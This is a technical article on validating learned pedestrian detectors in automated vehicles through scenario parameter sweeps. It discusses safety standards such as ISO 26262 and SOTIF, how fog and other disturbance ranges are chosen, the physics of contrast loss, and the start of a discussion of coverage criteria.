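# Validating learned perception in automated driving by covering scenario parameters

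## Scenario-based testing and the safety standards behind it

The perception component of an automated vehicle turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian" or "car". Engineers once programmed these components by hand, but Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues observe in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) that components trained from data have displaced them. Scenario-based testing means describing a traffic situation, running it in simulation, on a test track or on the road, and then repeating it under changed conditions, such as thicker fog, a lower sun, or a parked van that hides half of a pedestrian.

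A car with a front camera is driving at 50 km/h along a town street in fog when a pedestrian steps off the kerb forty metres ahead. The fog has removed most of the contrast between her coat and the road, and the detector has to output a box around her, labelled "pedestrian", many times a second. In the system that Aslam and colleagues built, each entry in the object list records the object's class, height, width and distance from the car, along with a time stamp and a confidence value. The planning software receives this list, not the image. If the list omits the pedestrian and no other sensor detects her, the car will not brake for her.

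A pedestrian on the road with no matching entry in the list is a missed detection, or false negative. An entry that matches no real object is a false detection, or false positive. Testers decide by convention whether an entry matches, usually by intersection over union, the area shared by the detector's box and the true box divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A box of the same size placed 10 pixels to the side shares 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels the two cover, which gives 0.6. At 20 pixels to the side, they share 2,000 of 6,000, or 0.33. Under the common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as a match, and the second counts as both a missed detection and a false detection, though a person looking at the image might well say the detector had found the pedestrian.

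Engineers discard detections whose confidence value is below a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but produces more phantom objects, so a detector's miss rate is defined only for a given cut-off. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector outputs 97 boxes, 92 of which match. Its recall (the share of real pedestrians found) is 92%, and its precision (the share of boxes that are right) is about 95%. Testers can't tell from either number whether the eight missed pedestrians were scattered over the test set or all stood in fog, which is a good reason to test each condition separately.

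### From a sentence to a test run

Before testing a car condition by condition, someone has to specify the conditions it is meant for, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system "is designed to function". These can include place, time of day and weather, as well as the system's own state, such as its speed and sensing capability. A note to the definition adds that "designed" here means "specified". An ODD is therefore a declaration by the manufacturer, and the tests check whether the car copes with all the conditions in it.

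Inside the ODD, testers describe situations at three levels of detail. A *functional scenario* describes the situation in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car in fog". A *logical scenario* uses parameters and ranges, for example fog density from 0 to 60%, distance to the pedestrian from 20 to 60 metres, and sun elevation from 0 to 45 degrees. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for every parameter, such as 20% fog, 40 metres and 15 degrees, and is the only kind that testers can run. The functional scenario doesn't specify which parameters to include, how far each should range, or which values to try, so testers have to choose them.

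A parameter sweep is a series of tests that steps through such values, and each value tried is a *level*. With four levels of fog (0, 20, 40 and 60%), five distances and four sun elevations, a full sweep takes 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 runs. Simulation makes this many runs practical. It also gives the tester a complete and objective record of everything present. ISO notes in its definition of a scene that such a record exists only in simulation, because every observer on a real road has an imperfect view of the scene. In a simulator the tester knows exactly where the pedestrian is, so software can score a miss automatically.

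A detector that misses a pedestrian in thin mist but detects her in thick fog is a difficult case for a parameter sweep. Most people assume that a detector that works in 60% fog also works in 10% fog, and a tester who shares that assumption has little reason to run tests in thin mist.

### Faults, and failures without a fault

Several safety standards apply to the pedestrian in the fog. Strictly, "functional safety" refers only to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken chip, a software bug, or a signal that never arrives, but the industry tends to use the term for all of these standards.

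A manufacturer that follows ISO 26262 starts by rating each hazard on how severe the injuries could be (S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for people to keep control (C0 to C3). Together, these ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. Higher levels require stricter work to prevent and control faults. Hazards below ASIL A are labeled QM, for quality management, and require no special safety measures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table in which a hazard rated S3 and C3 is ASIL D if exposure is high and ASIL A if exposure is very low.

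None of this covers how well a component performs when it has no fault. The draft new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* expressly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft on 14 October 2026, which runs into January 2027, so as of December 2026 the 2018 edition is still the published text.

The gap has its own standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers call SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken. The causes listed in its introduction include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions, and both fit the fog case closely. Its overview of which standard covers what also assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms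 to ISO 21448. The corresponding table in the 2021 draft had no separate row for them.

If a detector misses a pedestrian in fog while the camera, processor and code all work as built, the failure falls mainly under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). BSI, the British standards body, likewise describes SOTIF as distinct from functional safety. An early and well-known example is the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which Autopilot did not detect a white-sided lorry turning across the car's path under a bright sky. Aslam and colleagues note that the system had by then driven more than 200 million kilometres successfully.

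Small changes to the story of the foggy street move it from one standard to another:

| What goes wrong | Where it mainly belongs |
|---|---|
| A memory error corrupts the network's weights | ISO 26262 |
| Everything works, and the detector outputs no pedestrian in the fog | ISO 21448 |
| The specification left out people in wheelchairs, and the detector misses one | ISO 21448 |
| The driver who should be supervising has fallen asleep | ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse |
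| An intruder breaks into the car's systems and alters the images | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

An engineer who hears that a component is "QM under functional safety" may wrongly conclude that it has no bearing on safety. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue against this with the example of hands-off driving on divided highways. Low-level perception checks whether the car is inside its ODD. If it wrongly indicates that the car is inside, the function switches on and the driver lets go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262, the team rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. Their SOTIF analysis gave it the same severity and controllability, S2 and C2, and at those values ISO 21448 calls for a closer assessment of the remaining risk. The example shows that a QM rating does not determine whether a hazard's risk is acceptable under ISO 21448. It does not show how often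 a QM-rated hazard carries too much risk, because the example is constructed and the team assumes that the remaining risk is too high.

### Triggering conditions

The central idea in ISO 21448 is the *triggering condition*, a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the weakness it activated, such as low perception accuracy, is a *performance insufficiency* of the braking system.

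For the missed pedestrian, the triggering condition is fog of a certain density combined with a grey coat and a grey road. It activates an insufficiency in the detector, which then leaves the pedestrian off its object list. ISO calls such an error in one element an *output insufficiency*. If nothing downstream compensates, the car drives on, which is the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Harm follows if the pedestrian is in the way and nobody brakes or jumps aside in time. If a working radar would have detected the pedestrian, the detector's weakness is only one part of a *multiple-point* insufficiency, which becomes hazardous in combination with a weakness elsewhere. How a miss turns into a collision risk and how much of that risk is acceptable are separate questions.

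The definition does not require a triggering condition to have an extreme value. ISO allows for several conditions that build up gradually, which suits dusk and thickening fog. But fog at 12% would fit the definition as well as fog at 60%, even if the detector failed at 12% and worked at 60%. Testers who look for triggers only in the thickest fog are adding a restriction that is not in the standard.

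Wan's (2025) master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, starts from the premise that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions. ISO uses the term "potential triggering condition" for one that is suspected of causing the reaction but has not yet been shown to do so. One practical approach starts from an incident. In ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers*, part of the documentation of the OpenSCENARIO description format, an engineer logs the incident, runs a sensitivity analysis to see which parameters matter, and adds new logical scenarios if the existing ones cannot reproduce the incident in all its variants. Another approach starts from the ODD. In the University of York's *Defining operating scenarios*, the engineer defines the ODD, writes scenarios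 that cover it, and then checks the coverage, with data from vehicles in operation as a further check. The first approach is limited because it depends on an incident having happened, and the second because it depends on somebody having thought of the right parameter.

The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is the first, published in 2022. According to ISO's catalogue, a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

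### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts all scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. Testing and redesign are meant to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable.

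Developers shrink area 2 by fixing the hazards that tests reveal. Suppose a test shows that the detector misses the pedestrian at 50% fog. The developer can retrain it with more fog images, restrict the function (a lower top speed, or no driving at all in such fog), or hand control back to the driver. The developer then runs the test again. If the car now behaves safely, the scenario has moved into area 1 or out of the ODD.

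Developers shrink area 3 by finding new scenarios through long drives on public roads, track tests and simulations that go beyond the existing list. A hazardous scenario found this way moves into area 2, where the developer can deal with it. Developers can only estimate how many unknown hazardous scenarios remain in area 3. In the 2021 draft, ISO titled the two testing clauses after "known hazardous" and "unknown hazardous" scenarios and added the area numbers. The published edition refers only to known and unknown scenarios, which seems more accurate because a tester learns whether a scenario is hazardous by running it.

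A parameter sweep does not fit neatly into this scheme. The logical scenario "pedestrian in fog, 0 to 60%" is known because someone has specified it, but a sweep at 0, 20, 40 and 60% leaves the concrete scenario with 10% fog untested. If the sweep produces no misses, a developer will be inclined to put the whole range in area 1, marking it as safe. If the detector fails at 10%, that range then contains a hazardous scenario the developer does not know about. ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, which does not settle whether a range counts as one scenario or infinitely many. Inferring from four passes that the range is safe therefore requires an assumption about how the detector behaves between the tested levels, which the areas do not provide.

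### Standards for AI, for scenarios and for the safety argument

ISO 21448 was written for sensing systems in general, while ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with trained components in particular. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is an ISO document with less standing than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by errors and output insufficiencies of AI elements. It applies across the whole life cycle, including the derivation of safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architecture, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. ISO describes its focus as machine learning in general, without the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. In the foggy street example, the miss is still a SOTIF matter under ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds checks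 on how the detector was developed, such as whether the training data held enough people in fog. The first edition, from December 2024, is current but may be revised. Since 10 February 2026 one national catalogue has carried the ISO stage code 90.92, which normally marks a document for revision, while another still lists it simply as published.

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), is the standard closest to the practice of sweeping parameters. ISO wrote it to conform with SOTIF and to make SOTIF more specific. The developer sets safety test objectives, specifies the relevant space of scenarios, derives critical scenarios from risk factors, derives test scenarios that cover the space, turns these into concrete scenarios, runs them and evaluates the results. ISO distinguishes between looking for hazards by starting from the space of scenarios, as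 the standard mostly does, and starting from the system and its weaknesses. It compares these approaches to the two classic methods of fault analysis, one of which reasons back from an accident to its causes and the other forward from a broken part to its effects. One annex covers perception-related scenarios, and another covers random testing within set constraints to find unknown scenarios.

The framework applies only to limited-access highways, so our example of a pedestrian on a town street is outside its scope, though engineers can still use the method there. ISO 34503, a companion standard, gives a common vocabulary for describing an ODD, so that "fog" or "urban road" means the same thing to the manufacturer and the test laboratory.

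UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A completed parameter sweep is one piece of evidence, and whoever writes the safety case has to state which claim it supports and why.

Regulators have taken the same approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, built around a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules call for credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes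 that the rules prescribe no single performance metric. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its tests are enough, and the authority has to judge that argument.

The rules exist in two versions. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement that lets manufacturers sell an automated vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July 2026, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it is not yet in force in December 2026. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. The secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP that he expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The second version, Global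 Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) discusses it from a Canadian point of view.

### What does not carry over from ordinary software

Makers of conventional automotive software can judge whether they have tested enough by measuring how much of the code their tests execute and checking that every requirement in the specification has a test, but these long-standing methods don't help much with a trained detector.

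Code coverage works for ordinary programs because different parts of the code produce different behaviour. If a programmer writes "when visibility is below 100 metres, slow down", the program has two branches, and a test suite that never runs one of them leaves a behaviour untested. A neural network of the usual kind performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, foggy or clear. Processing a single test image can therefore execute practically every line of the code that runs the network, and the coverage tool will show close to 100% after one test. Whether the network detects people in fog depends on the numerical values of its weights, which line coverage does not measure.

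Many networks have too many possible paths to test them all. Each unit in these networks acts something like a branch, passing its input on if it is positive and outputting zero if it is not. A network with 1,000 such units has up to 2^1000 patterns of on and off, and real detectors have far more units. Researchers have proposed less exhaustive coverage measures that look inside the network. Code coverage is still useful for the conventional code around the network, such as the routines that decode the image or remove duplicate boxes.

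Aslam and colleagues conclude that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both assume comprehensive requirements specifications, and that trained perception systems lack them. Developers can write the requirement "Detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, since the person may be holding an umbrella, seen from behind or half hidden by a van. They collect examples instead, and the training set stands in for the part of the specification that they cannot write.

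That claim seems right for ISO 26262, but it is too strong for ISO 21448, which defines an "insufficiency of specification" as a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Its example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits. The standard allows for such gaps and makes searching for them part of the work. Aslam and colleagues are still right in practice that a tester cannot check off a list of requirements and declare the detector tested. But a tester can write down the conditions outside the network, such as fog, light, distance and occlusion, and the limits within which each may vary.

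## How parameter ranges are chosen

A logical scenario such as "fog from 0 to 60%" needs a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is rarely controversial, since zero fog is clear air, so testers put most of their effort into the upper one. They may take it from the manufacturer's declared ODD, official limits and expert judgement, recordings of traffic and weather, the physics of the sensor, or the point at which people can no longer make out the picture. These sources often give different values, and they don't all use the same units.

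### Limits the manufacturer declares

Suppose a manufacturer declares that its car drives itself only when visibility is at least 100 metres. The fog range then runs from clear air down to 100 metres of visibility. Thicker fog belongs to a separate test of whether the car detects that it has left its operational design domain (ODD) and hands over control or stops.

The manufacturer's declared operational design domain (ODD) is the easiest source to use, but the manufacturer controls it completely and can even set a limit after seeing where the car fails. For example, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association expects automated vehicles on limited-access highways to drive stably in crosswinds below 10 m/s, the range in which traffic runs without restrictions. Under its industry guideline, *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (fourth version, 2026), a manufacturer whose car loses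 control at 5 m/s has to declare that wind speed as an ODD boundary.

Ending the ODD where failures begin seems fair for wind, because a car that can't hold its lane in a 5 m/s wind won't hold it at 9 m/s either. It doesn't work for a detector that misses pedestrians in 8 to 14% fog but finds them in thinner or thicker fog. A limit at 8% would rule out almost all driving in fog. The ODD could instead exclude only the range from 8 to 14%, but then the car would have to measure fog to within a few percentage points to switch itself off at the right time.

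An ODD also supplies no range for a condition that nobody listed, such as a film of dried salt on the windscreen.

### What a car can reasonably be expected to meet

In 2019 the UN's vehicle forum set the goal that automated vehicles should cause no injury accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association judges the two properties separately and evaluates only events that have both. An event is foreseeable if people can normally anticipate it from past cases, the circumstances or expert knowledge. The association counts an event as preventable if a competent and careful human driver who never stops paying attention could have avoided it.

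For disturbances to perception, the association takes ranges from law and regulation and from statistics. In its example, roads close when visibility falls below 50 metres, so the fog range ends there. For rainfall intensity, brightness and the height of the sun, the developer uses statistics to find the values that are reasonably likely to occur.

Legal limits have the advantage that an auditor can look them up. But authorities set them with human drivers in mind, and a 50-metre closure rule does not help in a country that keeps its roads open in thick fog. The law also does not always give a single number. The association cites a duty to repair steps in the road surface from 15 centimetres when it discusses perception, but maintenance thresholds of 3 centimetres on highways and 4 on other roads when it discusses vehicle control. These rules may well serve different purposes, but a developer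 who wants the foreseeable range of steps has to choose between numbers that differ by a factor of about four or five.

### Recorded traffic and weather

Data can make "foreseeable" less subjective. The simplest method is to record how often each value of a parameter occurs and exclude the rarest ones. But the results can be badly wrong if the developer does this for each parameter separately.

Suppose it rains during 10% of all hours, the road is wet during 20%, and the road is always wet when it rains. A developer who treats rain and wetness as independent will include rain on a dry road in the ranges and expect it in 10% × 80% = 8% of hours, though it never happens. The developer will also expect rain on a wet road in 2% of hours, when the true figure is 10%. Even if ten parameters really are independent, dropping the rarest 1% of each leaves almost 10% of all situations outside at least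 one range.

The developer therefore needs the *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each combination of values. Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, fitted such distributions to records from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. The records included 13.6 million cases in which the car ahead braked hard, and 4.1 million cases of a similar deceleration scenario from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. For the first set, they used four parameters: the car's speed, its headway time (the gap to the car ahead, in seconds), the sideways offset between the cars, and how hard the car ahead braked. Headway time tends to fall as speed rises, so treating the two as independent would give the wrong probabilities here too.

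Their method separates the shape of each parameter's own distribution from the way the parameters depend on each other. For two parameters, the joint density is

f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂) × c(u₁, u₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ describe the distribution of each parameter alone. The value u₁ is the share of cases in which the first parameter is at or below x₁, so the median speed has u₁ = 0.5. The value u₂ is defined the same way for the second parameter. The function c, the density of the *copula*, accounts for dependence between the parameters. It equals 1 everywhere if they are independent, is greater than 1 for combinations that occur more often than they would under independence, and is 0 for impossible combinations.

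Reichenbächer and colleagues began with f₁ and f₂, placing a small bell curve on every recorded value and adding the curves up. This let them reproduce lopsided distributions and distributions with several peaks. For the dependence they used a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of several multi-dimensional bell curves, in this case four. They divided the mixture's joint density by the product of its own single-parameter densities, which leaves only the dependence:

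c(u₁, u₂) = ψ(z₁, z₂) / (ψ₁(z₁) × ψ₂(z₂))

In this formula, ψ is the mixture's density, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are its densities for each parameter alone, and z₁ is the value that the mixture's first coordinate falls below with probability u₁. No closed formula gives the best-fitting mixture, so the team searched for it numerically. They also had to add mild constraints on the mixture's average and spread, because many mixtures produce the same copula. To generate a new scenario, a tester draws a point from the mixture, converts each coordinate into a probability between 0 and 1, and looks up the speed or headway time that corresponds to that probability.

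A simpler copula, built from a single bell curve, can only represent parameters that rise together or move in opposite directions over their whole range. In the deceleration scenario, it did much worse than the mixture copula. Reichenbächer and colleagues measured how much probability they would have to move, and how far, to turn each model's distribution into the real one, and got 11.8 for the simple copula and 1.69 for the mixture copula. An ordinary Gaussian mixture without a copula did slightly better, at 1.65. In the hard-braking scenario, the mixture copula did best, at 0.436, against 0.511 and 0.542 for the other two. Which mixture method is better therefore depends on the data, but there is little reason to assume that the parameters are independent.

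All of these parameters describe traffic, and the team leaves road and weather conditions to future work. The cars also sent a record only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that this does not affect their comparison of methods, and they seem right, but it would matter a great deal for testing perception. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian in thin mist, the car may not detect anything critical, and the tester would then get no record of the miss.

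The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association complains that public driving data consist mostly of images and trajectories and often lack information on why a sensor made an error. It uses data to check its list of scenarios for omissions and to quantify the scenarios, but does not derive the list from data. An annex of ISO 34502 covers whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges.

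Weather data can help testers cover weak disturbances if they sample fog values in proportion to how often they occur. Thin mist is more common than dense fog in most places, so this sampling produces many tests in thin mist, which testers would miss if they used only the most extreme value in the data.

### The physics of the sensor

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association starts from how each sensor works, because a developer has to know what rain, for example, does to the signal. It sorts the causes of disturbances by where they arise: in the car or sensor (a crooked mount, dirt on the lens), in the surroundings (fog, a wet road, other vehicles), or in the object to be recognised (the colour of a pedestrian's clothes). It then sorts the effects separately for each sensor.

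| Sensor | How the association sorts the effects | Its rating of fog |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Changes in the echo's frequency, phase or strength; noise; unwanted echoes | Small impact, whether light or dense |
| Lidar, which scans with a laser | Errors in scan timing; changes in the strength or direction of the returning light; noise and stray reflections | Great impact |
| Camera | Problems in the optics, image sensor or image processing, then in extracting features, classifying, locating and tracking | Large effect when the fog is in front of the object |

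For each sensor, the association arranges causes and effects in a grid. If several causes lead to the same effect, it lets the tester choose one to represent the rest. Dirt on the radar cover and rain in the air, for example, can both weaken an echo. This reduces an endless list of road conditions to a finite set of tests. But the tester must choose a cause whose range covers the ODD, so that the test conditions are "equivalent to or more severe than" those the car is expected to encounter.

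Two causes that each halve the strength of an echo are plausibly interchangeable, but this is much less plausible for causes that degrade the images given to a trained camera detector. Fog and a smeared lens may lower a pedestrian's contrast by the same amount, yet the detector may have been trained on thousands of foggy images and hardly any taken through a smeared lens. The association recognizes that training matters, since its camera grid has a column headed "Not in learning data", but an engineer can't fill in that column from the laws of optics.

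The scenario-based analysis in ISO 34502 identifies reasonably foreseeable risk factors and considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. The standard explicitly leaves the limits of a machine-learning algorithm that classifies detected objects to the analysis that starts from the system. A regulator can therefore reuse the same scenarios for many cars, but the scenario-based analysis would not lead anyone to test in weak fog if the only reason to do so lies in the weights of one particular network.

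In the Japanese framework, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's pass criterion covers whole parameter ranges, while its guidance on choosing tests mainly covers the severe end. To pass, the car has to avoid collisions throughout the defined ranges, even when testers add perception disturbances to a difficult traffic scenario. (The criterion applies to the complete car, so a car would pass if its radar made up for a camera miss.) Under the guidance on choosing tests, disturbances should be at least as severe as those in the ODD, and concrete scenarios come from the boundary between safe and unsafe states, among other criteria. Both rules save a lot of work if performance gets steadily worse as the disturbance grows, but a tester who follows them may never test mild disturbances such as weak fog.

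### What people can still recognise

Another way to set the upper end is to test human perception. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue that a change to an image that does not affect a person's answer should not affect the machine's answer either. They ran an experiment with about 2,000 participants to measure how much change people tolerate.

Each participant saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, then had to choose between "car" and "not car". The photographs were either originals or had one of eight alterations, including frost, defocus blur, lower contrast and added noise. For each alteration, Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers for every image, or 80,000 in all. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

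They then sorted the pairs by how much the alteration had changed the image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared people's accuracy in each part of the scale with their accuracy on the originals. The human-tolerated range ends where accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount. The limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter, a random shift in colours and brightness.

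Hu and colleagues used these limits to test 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Most of the shortfalls were small. ResNet-50, a standard network, lost about half a percentage point of accuracy under noise that people tolerate. The tests in that example used 10,000 randomly drawn pairs with the noise strength chosen at random, so the method covers weak strengths that fixed levels would skip. But the score is an average over the whole range. If a network failed on half the images within a band of noise strengths that makes up 2% of the draws, its average accuracy would fall by one percentage point. The engineer would see that something was wrong but couldn't tell from the score which strengths caused the failures.

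The experiment also differs from driving. Deciding whether a photograph contains a car is easier than placing a box around a pedestrian forty metres away, but a driver has more than a fifth of a second to look and sees a moving scene. Hu and colleagues stress that the limits hold only for images similar to those in the experiment, and they give different limits for a set of low-resolution images. A manufacturer would need a new experiment with its own camera and task.

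*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) uses a quicker version of the same idea. It presents a software tool that alters camera images, either in a stored dataset or live in a driving simulator. For the tool's 38 static alterations, such as blur and fog, three assessors independently increased the strength until a person could no longer confidently tell from the image what the car should do. Where the assessors agreed, the developers set the maximum just below that point and divided the resulting range into five uniform levels.

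Asking people what the car should do is closer to driving than asking them whether there is a car in the picture. But three people is a very small sample, and as far as the description of the procedure shows, they had no time limit. Their judgement may also depend on the scene. An image may show clearly where the road goes but hide a pedestrian, and someone who doesn't know the pedestrian is there could be confident but wrong about what the car should do.

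Parameter ranges based on human limits can also be too lenient. If a manufacturer's ODD includes fog in which people can't recognise a pedestrian, the detector or another sensor still has to cope with it. The association's limit of 50 metres is based on law and the assessors' limit on legibility, and a careful tester would use whichever is more severe.

### What "fog 40%" means

To compare the two limits, the tester has to convert one into the other, and this is harder than it looks. A simple fog filter blends every pixel with a uniform grey. At 40%, each pixel is 40% grey and 60% original, so every object in the picture keeps 60% of its contrast, whether it is five metres away or fifty. Real fog removes more contrast the further away an object is. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance at which only 5% of the light from a beam gets through. In uniform fog with visibility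 V, an object at distance d therefore keeps a share of its contrast equal to

0.05^(d/V)

At a visibility of 100 metres, for example, a pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 0.05^0.4, or about 30%, of her contrast, a loss of about 70%. The following table gives the loss at three distances used in the foggy-street scenario. Each loss is also the filter setting that would imitate the fog at that distance.

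| Visibility | Pedestrian at 20 m | At 40 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 200 m | 26% | 45% | 59% |
| 100 m | 45% | 70% | 83% |
| 50 m | 70% | 91% | 97% |

"Fog 40%" therefore has no single value in metres. It means a visibility of about 235 metres for the pedestrian at 40 metres, and about 117 metres for one at 20 metres. The example's range of 0 to 60% ends at a visibility of about 130 metres for the pedestrian at 40 metres. A tester who completed that sweep and reported that the detector works in fog would not have tested it anywhere near the 50-metre visibility at which Japanese roads close. Some filters do account for distance, but then the tester has to know the distance of every pixel and which formula the filter uses.

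Numbered severity levels have the same problem. In ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered photographs, each alteration comes at five preselected strengths. Hu and colleagues compared these with what people tolerate and found that the ImageNet-C range extends beyond the human limit for brightness but stops short of it for noise, frost and defocus blur. In PerturbationDrive, level 5 of a static alteration is defined as the three assessors' limit. For moving overlays such as rain and smoke, Leonhard and colleagues use opacity as the scale, with level 5 at 100%. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim such as "the detector works up to severity 3" without knowing the tool and the alteration.

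The differences can affect which network looks best. Hu and colleagues compared seven networks on images damaged by JPEG compression. They report that the network RLAT ranked first on a benchmark like ImageNet-C but built from smaller pictures, and fifth when they scored loss of accuracy over the human-tolerated range.

One remedy is to measure how much the alteration changed the image instead of quoting the filter setting. Hu and colleagues did this in their experiment with a scale from 0 to 1, based on *visual information fidelity*, a formula that estimates how good an altered image looks to people by comparing it with the original. The score is 1 for an unchanged image and lower for a degraded one, and the visual change is 1 minus this score. They set the visual change to 0 if the alteration improves the image or is invisible according to a second formula. The same filter setting can then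 produce different values on different images, as it should, because brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a pale one.

This makes frost and blur easier to compare than level numbers do, but only for the image as a whole. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high takes up 0.2% of a 1920 × 1080 image, so a disturbance that erased only her would barely affect the measurement. The fidelity formula also suits only alterations that amount to weakening the local signal and adding noise, which excludes a parked van that hides half of her. For fog, a tester could report visibility in metres and the pedestrian's remaining contrast alongside the visual change, which seems more useful than any single number.

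Leonhard and colleagues also rank their alterations by how much each one degrades the steering of a driving network. They tested one network, DAVE-2, with 49 alterations at five levels on ten simulated roads, for a total of 2,450 runs. The ranking works for the automatic search they needed it for, but it would be circular as a general scale of severity because it depends on the network under test. A weak disturbance that happened to make DAVE-2 leave the road would rank as a strong one.

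### The weak end of the range

All of these methods are mainly for choosing the upper limit. The lowest strength above zero usually follows from how the range is divided. With five evenly spaced levels, level 1 is a fifth of the maximum, and nothing weaker gets tested. Leonhard and colleagues set the minimum for their moving overlays directly, at 20% opacity. The standard range therefore excludes smoke or snow at 10% opacity, although a driver would pass through it when entering any thicker cloud.

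In the foggy-street sweep, the lowest level above zero is 20% fog, which for the pedestrian at 40 metres corresponds to a visibility of about 540 metres. The sweep leaves out the haze, mist and thinner fogs between that level and perfectly clear air. Weather records may not fill the gap, because meteorologists record fog only when visibility is below 1,000 metres. At that visibility, the pedestrian has lost 11% of her contrast. A developer who takes the fog range from hours recorded as foggy will start the range at 11% and miss a detector that fails at 10%.

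Even a requirement that includes weak disturbances can miss such a failure. Besides accuracy, Hu and colleagues test whether a network gives the same answer for the altered image as for the original. No network can be expected to do so every time, so they compare its consistency over the whole human-tolerated range with its consistency on the least altered images. A network that changes its answer on 6% of the least altered images but on only 3% over the whole range would pass, because its poor consistency on the least altered images lowers the standard it has to meet. Their separate accuracy requirement guards against this by comparing the network with its own results on unaltered images.

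Something similar to this reversal appears in their frost results. One network, ANT_SIN, kept 99.0% of its answers on the least altered images and 99.3% over the whole range. The difference is too small to show that the network handles heavy frost better than light frost, but an engineer who saw only the passing average would not think to check whether it does.

Testing the weak end takes fairly few extra runs. Adding levels at 5 and 10% to the foggy-street sweep would raise it from 80 runs to 120, though detecting failures confined to a narrow range of strengths may still require finer steps. A tester could also choose the lowest strength for a reason, such as the thinnest mist the car will drive through every week, and record that reason alongside the reason for the maximum.

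## What coverage criteria count

After choosing ranges and levels for the foggy street, testers need a rule for which runs to make before they stop. This rule, called a coverage criterion, lists the items the tests must include, such as fog levels or pairs of conditions. The coverage figure is the share of those items tested so far.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two conditions for coverage criteria from an earlier report, *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015). Testers must be able to calculate a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and failures found are easy to count, but both fail the first condition, because kilometres have no upper limit and nobody knows how many failures there are in total. Coverage figures therefore count other things,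 usually conditions in the car's surroundings.

### Levels, combinations and pairs

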